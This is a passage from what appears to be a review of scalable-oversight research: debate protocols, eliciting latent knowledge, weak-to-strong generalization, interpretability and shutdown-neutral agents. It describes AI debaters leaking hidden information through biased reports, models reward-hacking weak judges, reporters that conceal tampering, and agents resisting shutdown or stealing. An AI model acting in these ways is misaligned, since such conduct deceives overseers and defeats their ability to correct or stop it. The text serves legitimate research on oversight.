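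Prover-estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, avoids this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. The claimant splits its claim into a few smaller ones, and the challenger estimates the probability that each is true. The claimant then picks one of these claims for the next round and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the claimant is right, its reward grows with how far off the estimate was. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates.

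Suppose the claimant splits its argument into ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The challenger gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. That estimate is off by only 0.1 for the nine true claims, and the claimant can find the false one only by luck. If the claimant hides the flaw again in the next round, the typical error falls to 0.01. The claimant therefore earns very little, and the challenger wins without finding the flaw.

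This guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The challenger's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so each split must contain few claims. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but it constructs them using the true answers at every step. Obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power, so training would have to find the estimates some other way.

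### What a stable argument is

A challenger in this protocol can also defeat a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. An honest claimant therefore needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When ρ is low, small probabilities of error in the supporting claims lead to only a small probability of error in the conclusion.

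| Argument | Claims it relies on | False claims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, since 66 of 99 do | 66 | 17 | About 4 |
| Most studies support a drug, since 50 of 99 do | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| A proof is valid, since all 100 of its steps are | 100 | 1 | 100 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The claimant splits its claim into parts and answers each one. If the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, the challenger points this out and wins. Otherwise the challenger picks one part at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part. In the table's first row, if most studies do not support the drug, at least 17 of the claimant's 66 answers must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least about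 26 per cent of the time, even if the challenger doesn't know which they are.

A debate with d levels of splitting exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements if each claim split into 99 parts. The guarantee now holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the challenger's winning strategy can depend on the claimant's.

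Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people for judgements and cannot examine how they reach them. Any such protocol needs roughly ρᵈ judgements, so changing the rules of debate will not be enough to make unstable arguments practical to judge.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of what the method can't handle, because one bad step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking programs, which is how people could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Safety claims are harder because no program can check them. A plan may be safe only if none of a hundred things goes wrong, and a successor is under control only if it obeys in every situation that might arise. Stated this way, both claims are as fragile as a proof, and it is unclear how many such claims anyone could restate as stable arguments.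 At least the protocols fail in the safer direction, since they reject a true claim when its only support is unstable.

### Judges who make mistakes, and debaters with other aims

These proofs treat human judgements as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a reviewer who makes mistakes and rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check lowers the chance that a false claim passes, but also the chance that a true one does. If a person wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound claims, an honest claimant would get through all 190 debates in the example above only 15 per cent of the time. Repeating a failed check would help if the mistakes were random, but not if the person made the same mistake each time.

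Splitting the work can still help, because a person may manage several small checks when one large check is too demanding. But Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

A correct verdict may not be enough either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that a debater can usually win in many ways and may choose among them for its own reasons. In their example, a debater truthfully establishes that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance was to blame, though nobody had asked it to determine the cause.

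They analysed this in a version of doubly efficient debate where the claimant reports a probability at each step. The claimant shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. A small enough shift barely affects its chance of winning, but an observer can work out the fact from many such reports. If the claimant halves the shift to make it harder to notice, it needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the challenger object to a steady drift over a run of recent rounds. With this rule, an unbiased claimant with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one whose drift is above the detectable level wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Catching smaller drifts requires longer runs and more work from the judge. The rule also covers only this way of revealing information.

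### Experiments with people and models

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2022, short debates about a reading passage did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

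Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as judges on unfamiliar science and technology topics, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. After the judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy did not help. When the researchers combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are real gains, but guessing would score 50 per cent, and an overseer who is wrong about a third of the time would be a poor safeguard.

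Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When no false beliefs had been planted in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time, so discussion in these panels moved judges towards correct answers.

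Some evidence supports the idea that lying is a handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. The questions were subjective, though, so the experiment tested whether sincerity helps a debater rather than whether truth does.

The most important measurement for long-term control is how oversight changes as the skill gap between judge and debater grows. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 with four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

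Elasky and colleagues' own experiment used five pairs of models. The first two pairs below worked on logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with hearing only from the proposer. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

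| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

The size of the gap alone does not explain these results. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairs where it did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Further rounds after the first critique had no measurable benefit.

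Very weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this method raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

Those experiments test debate on finished models, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as the judge. When they trained a model on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to exploit the judge's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. When they also trained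 a critic to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3 per cent when they trained on the correct answers instead. With a still weaker judge, reward hacking set in faster, but an extra round of debate offset this.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both groups could see what was happening because the mathematics problems had known answers. Developers would use debate mainly on tasks without known answers, where they could not easily tell when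 accuracy had begun to fall.

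## From 2021: getting a stronger system to report what it knows

Debate helps a judge only with what the debaters can argue in a way a person can follow. A capable system may also know things that it learned by fitting data and could not easily argue for. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) assumed for the sake of argument that methods like debate work as intended. They found that people would still face the problem of how to train a system to tell them what it knows, including things they cannot check. They worked on this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

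### The diamond in the vault

ARC's toy model is a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and machinery that only an AI can operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge a sample of predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video that model scores highest.

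Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one of them lets a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. The video would still seem to show the diamond in place, but the predictor could hardly get that video right without also predicting that the screen would go up. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say a system "knows" a fact. Some feature of its computation tracks the fact, and the system predicts better because of it. They offer this as a working test, not a definition of knowledge.

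More cameras would help for a while, but people would need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. It would be better to ask the system itself. Developers can attach a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

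Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" finds the part of the calculation that represents the diamond and reports what is there. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

| What happens | Part of the training? | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
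| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | No | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

As with the coin in CoinRun, good results in training cannot show which of these the reporter has learned. Mistakes by the people who label the training cases also make training favour the human simulator. If they are fooled in 50 cases out of 10,000, the simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 99.5 per cent of them.

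### Better-informed labels

ARC treats the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. A single convincing counterexample is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the results. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while an honest one gets it right.

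The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter makes no avoidable mistakes in training and fails only later, when the AI uses an attack that no person could have thought of, perhaps one that depends on an unfamiliar fact about transistors.

People could use AI assistants to extend their knowledge, including through debate. But training a network to predict something can take much less computing power than training one to explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also say why a particular protein folds as it does. If the explanations need far more computing power than the predictor did, a developer limited to a similar amount will have a predictor that has learned things the assistants cannot teach anyone. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person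 possible within that limit and still fail to mention the tampering.

Each of these proposals changes the labels, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that better labels alone cannot guarantee honesty. They first separate honesty from truth. An agent's answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

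where o is what the agent has observed and P stands for its own probabilities. An AI that reads a weather station's instruments, thinks sunshine 70 per cent likely and answers "sunny" is honest even if the sky turns out to be grey.

Suppose an evaluator rewards whichever answers look right to it. If its mistakes during training follow a pattern that can be learned, every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator, and the agent's scores would not reveal it.

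The proof of the weaker result is close to a restatement of the diamond problem, since no set of labels can separate two reporters that give the same answers on every labelled example. Real training, however, finds some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem does not establish how often it would find the wrong one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide up the world in the same way. ARC considers a mismatch between the two a central difficulty, because a predictor that calculates with atoms may have nothing inside it that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

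### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers need some other way to favour the honest one. Penalising complicated reporters looks promising, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

The counterexample to penalising complexity is a very large predictor. The simulator's size stays fixed because it depends on how complicated people are, but the translator may grow with the predictor. If, for illustration, the simulator needs a billion parameters and the translator needs one for every ten in the predictor, the translator is simpler until the predictor reaches ten billion parameters. After that, the penalty favours the simulator, so it would fail for the systems that most exceed their overseers.

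Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the final predicted video is suspect. Developers could reward reporters that answer from earlier stages of the calculation.

A thief might tamper with the camera first and decide only afterwards whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is compromised, people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe still depends on the thief's decision. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe will finish earlier than an honest one, and will give the wrong answer whenever the thief steals the diamond.

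Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. To win, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and ARC then found new ones. One winning proposal, from Sam Marks, was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. If a thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, the whole movement eventually fits between two frames of the video. At that point a human simulator suddenly changes its answer, but a direct translator does not. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change to the predictor but corresponds to a large change in the world, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers jump.

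There is still no general solution, meaning a method that works however training happens to shape the system. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that one is possible at perhaps 50 per cent. Friedl and colleagues did not offer one in 2026. ARC has since turned to formal explanations of how networks produce their behaviour, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

ARC's standard is severe, and a method that fails in an invented worst case may still work well on the systems people actually build. Christiano and colleagues say that even the simplest approaches are worth trying. Their most promising proposals penalize computing time and answers that are inconsistent across many cases, and they consider the counterexamples to these far from conclusive.

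### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the practical side of the question, using a small language model to represent human overseers and a large one to represent a system more capable than its overseers.

They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to some task, and had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. That score is the ceiling. The measure of success is

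share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the share is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or one half. The share would be 0 for a student that only copied its teacher, and close to 1 for a student that used the faulty labels as a hint about what its trainers wanted and answered from its own knowledge.

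| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Standard language tests, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student | About half |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About a tenth, and rarely more than a fifth |

On the language tests, the share rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. The poor result in the last row matters more for control because developers use models of human preference to train chatbots, which makes that task the closest to real oversight.

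Burns and colleagues list two main reasons their experiment may overstate how well the method works. First, future systems will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little practice in predicting those of a small classifier. Future systems may therefore copy their teachers more easily, which is the human simulator problem again. Second, people already do the tasks in the experiment and write about them, so GPT-4's training text probably contained much of the relevant knowledge. Knowledge that no person has would not be there in the same form, and may be harder to draw out.

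### When a student can outdo its teacher

A student has to disagree with its teacher to do better. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as the disagreement between them. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and they differ by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student can disagree and be wrong. The paper also finds that too much training on a weak teacher's labels leads the student to fit the teacher's errors.

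*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain in theory where a correct disagreement could come from. It represents the right answer as a direction v in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and the student as a direction w that training turns step by step. In this model, a student that starts in a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, because in so many dimensions it starts at almost a right angle to v, and random noise swamps the faint signal.

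Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, can put the student close enough to v to escape this. Within a certain region around v, the average training step satisfies

g · (w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖,

where g is the gradient that training follows downhill, μ is the strength of the pull towards the right answer and φ limits how far the teacher's bias can distort it. The right-hand side is positive only while the distance from w to v is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, a student that starts at a distance of 0.4 improves until it reaches about 0.2, and then the guarantee runs out. More labels from the same teacher don't help, because its bias stays the same.

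Yao and colleagues' proof covers a tiny region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around v, although in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of versions of language models from two families, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions did not outdo their teachers, but later ones did, after a fairly abrupt change.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes even more about what the student knows. Pre-training has already given it a small set of s dimensions that contains the right direction, and the teacher's labels only have to guide it toward that direction within the set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student then needs roughly s^(3/2) examples, or about 1,000 if s is 100, even if the full space has a million dimensions. Without that pre-training, a learner in the same space would need at least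 about a million examples.

Their proof also shows that the student keeps its other skills, which ordinary training on correct answers can destroy. But it requires a teacher whose own direction is almost exactly right, and it guarantees only that the student's error will fall to about the level of the teacher's. The result explains well how weak labels could draw out knowledge, but it is much less useful as evidence that a student will correct a teacher who is badly wrong. Both papers also assume that the student already has the knowledge.

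Whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20 photographs in 100. If the mistakes are scattered at random, no simple rule predicts them, and a student that looks for simple rules will tend to ignore them. If the mislabeled photographs are the 20 taken at night, then "do the opposite at night" fits the labels perfectly and is easy to learn. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes covers the extreme case, in which the best possible student always copies them. People's mistakes often follow a pattern like this because people share blind spots.

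Training a model to copy a weaker one can lower its score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a student that scored 56.7 per cent on competition mathematics to match a smaller teacher that scored 51.3 per cent. The student's score fell to about 50 per cent.

They then tried passing on only what the teacher had gained from its own latest round of training. For each possible next word, they compared the teacher's probabilities before and after that round, using

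log(probability after) − log(probability before).

The student gets about +1.4 for a word whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and about −1.4 for one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.1. The student rose to 63.1 with this training. The subtraction removes many of the small model's habits, including the bad ones it had before. However, the teacher had improved by practising on problems whose answers a computer could check. The useful signal therefore came from the checker, and overseers who cannot check the answers have no such signal to pass on.

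### Looking inside the model

The impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on what an agent does. Developers can also examine the network itself, and interpretability researchers try to work out what its internal activity means. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as whether the diamond is there, from the numbers inside the network.

A probe needs labelled examples, which raises the diamond problem again. If people supply the labels, the probe may find the part of the network that represents what people would believe. A probe can also appear to find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions,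 because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper points out that probes and several other tools can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

Newer tools need fewer labels. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that puts into words a network's activity partway through its calculation. If a model is asked for the capital of the country where a river rises, the country is an intermediate step that may not appear in its answer, but a lens might detect it. In their tests, the new lens found such steps more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

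The need for such tools has become more urgent because developers can learn less from what models write down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

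Lindsey's post of December 3, 2026, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proven difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems more directly related to safety.

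Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. The people who first studied one well-known image network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them made sense. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, an honest reporter would be easier to build, but someone would still have to find which neurons to read to answer a question such as whether the camera shows what is really there.

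Any tool that turns a network's activity into text is a reporter. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing such a tool by deliberately giving a model hidden knowledge and checking whether the tool can recover it. This is a better test than whether the text sounds right, which is how people will be tempted to judge it. The researchers know the correct answer even though the model does not state it. The test can quickly expose a bad tool, but a good score is harder to interpret because the planted knowledge is always something a person understood well enough to plant.

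## From 2023: agents with no preference about how long they run

A system that truthfully reported what it knew would help people decide when to stop it, but it would still have to let them stop it. The shutdown models of the 2010s tried to ensure this by adjusting what an agent gains from being off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked more generally which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley posted three theorems on this in 2023 and published them in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The theorems led to a proposal to train agents that have no preference about how long they run.

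### Why most preferences lead to interference

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent one and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The first theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
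2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. If it prefers A to B, it wants a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
4. It does not mind when probability moves between outcomes it likes equally.
5. It predicts what it would do at the next step in each case, and uses those predictions to choose now.
6. It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, and not about the interference itself.

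An agent that prefers the outcome without a shutdown will then try to prevent the button press. This shifts 40 percentage points of probability to the outcome it prefers, and none of the assumptions give it a reason not to. An agent that prefers the outcome with a shutdown has the same reason to cause the press. Soares and colleagues proved something similar in 2015 for agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley assumes only that the agent has preferences, without assigning numbers to them.

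An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would have no such reason to interfere. The second theorem shows that this can rarely happen if the agent's preferences are "complete", meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. If it ranks three facts in a short run exactly equal to two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short run. Each short-run outcome can therefore tie with at most one long-run outcome. At most six of the 36 possible pairings are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

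The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose the agent would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, and doesn't care whether it spends a step switched off or finding nothing. It will then also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown, and agents without patience are not very useful.

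To avoid these results, designers have to break at least one assumption. Armstrong's correction term breaks the first, because it makes the value of a shutdown depend on what the agent would otherwise have gained. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would break the sixth, but Thornley doubts that developers could make the dislike general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Thornley instead drops the assumption of completeness.

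### Preferences with gaps

Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, even if the law career paid an extra £100 a year. This differs from ranking the two careers exactly equal, because then any small bonus would make them prefer the one that came with it. An agent whose preferences have gaps like this can want more facts in every run and still have no preference between short runs and long ones.

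In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. The coffee robot would prefer five coffees to four in a five-turn run, and nine to eight in a ten-turn run. It would have no preference between five coffees in the short run and nine in the long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

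Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent gives every run length some probability, whatever it does. Its choices are therefore between gambles over the same lengths, and it can have preferences about those gambles.

To work out what these preferences would be, Thornley needs the extra principle that an agent with no preference between certain outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely than others. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

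The agent is therefore neutral, meaning it never accepts a loss to shift probability between run lengths. An option counts as a loss if it leaves the agent worse off for at least one possible length and better off for none. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips expects people to shut it down at one of two times.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
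|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing the shutdown yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 at one length and 3 instead of 2 at the other, so the neutral agent allows it.

Thornley expects ordinary training to teach the extra principle. If an agent picks at random between two cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't mind which it brings, so training would discourage it from bribing the barista for a particular cup. The argument is weaker for shutdown, because users often do care whether an agent runs long enough to finish, and developers would be training it to choose lengths at random anyway. An agent might therefore learn to choose at random but still give something up to influence how long it runs.

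Neutrality also prevents resistance only when resisting would hinder the agent's task, a condition that Holtman's agent needed too. Thornley thinks this condition nearly always holds, because resisting takes effort that the agent could spend making paperclips. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button, but people could guard against this by having several buttons.

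Another problem arises if surviving an attempted shutdown would be evidence of the agent's own power. The agent might then expect 10 paperclips in the late case if it resists, instead of 2, so neither option is better for both lengths and neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist so little that, in the example, its chance of avoiding the early shutdown would rise only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This answer is ingenious but would be uncomfortable to rely on.

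### Planning, stealing and a coin toss

A useful agent has to be able to invest. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if people shut it down early and the second if they do so late, so neutrality alone does not decide. By adding some standard assumptions about rational choice, Thornley proves that the agent picks the option X with the highest value of

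Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what the option leads to if the run has length l, and u_l is the agent's expected utility for runs of that length. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the alternative scores 1 + 1 = 2, so it invests. The formula contains no probabilities of run lengths. Designers can build in fixed weights, for example to make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely, but the agent gains nothing by changing the real odds. Unlike Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, a neutral agent with suitable weights would not make long-term investments when people are about to stop it.

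Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person might still save for the future but might also be reckless. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is still running afterwards.

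Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. Developers would have to get neutrality right the first time, but could then correct the agent's other preferences by trial and error. This is an advantage when the harm is a theft that someone can repay, but less so when the agent can do something irreversible before anyone stops it.

The coin-toss failure of 2015 also returns in a new form. Suppose the agent earns $2 in any case, and its next step will earn another $3 if a coin lands heads and nothing more if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, people will probably shut the agent down before it can collect the $3. Its expected earnings are $2 given an early shutdown and $2.50 given a late one. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist the shutdown only if the coin lands heads. A larger share of late shutdowns will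 then follow heads, which raises expected earnings given a late shutdown to $3.33. Expected earnings given an early one stay at $2, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the agent's total from 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 to 1 + 2.33 = 3.33, so the agent does not build it. The break-even price is about 42 cents. Thornley therefore recommends making such arrangements expensive, and expects a neutral agent to choose the cheapest method, which people would probably notice because hiding it costs extra.

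### Rewarding an agent for varying its run length

Armstrong and Holtman specified utility functions without saying how to train an agent to have them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training neutral agents. An agent goes through the same small world many times, and each run earns less if the agent has often chosen that run length before. On the i-th run the reward is

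λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, n is how often it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that the agent does not lose reward merely because short runs offer less.

With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and an agent that always does as well as it can, the first run earns 1. On the second run, repeating the same length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and switching earns about 1.05. If the agent chooses the same length in each of the first ten runs, choosing it again in the eleventh earns only 0.59. The agent would do best to alternate, but it cannot tell what it chose before because every run looks the same to it, so its best policy is to pick each length half the time.

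The researchers score the result on two measures. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is

Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / m_l,

where C is the number of coins collected and m_l is the most that any agent could expect to collect in a run of length l. It measures how well the agent does given the length it chose.

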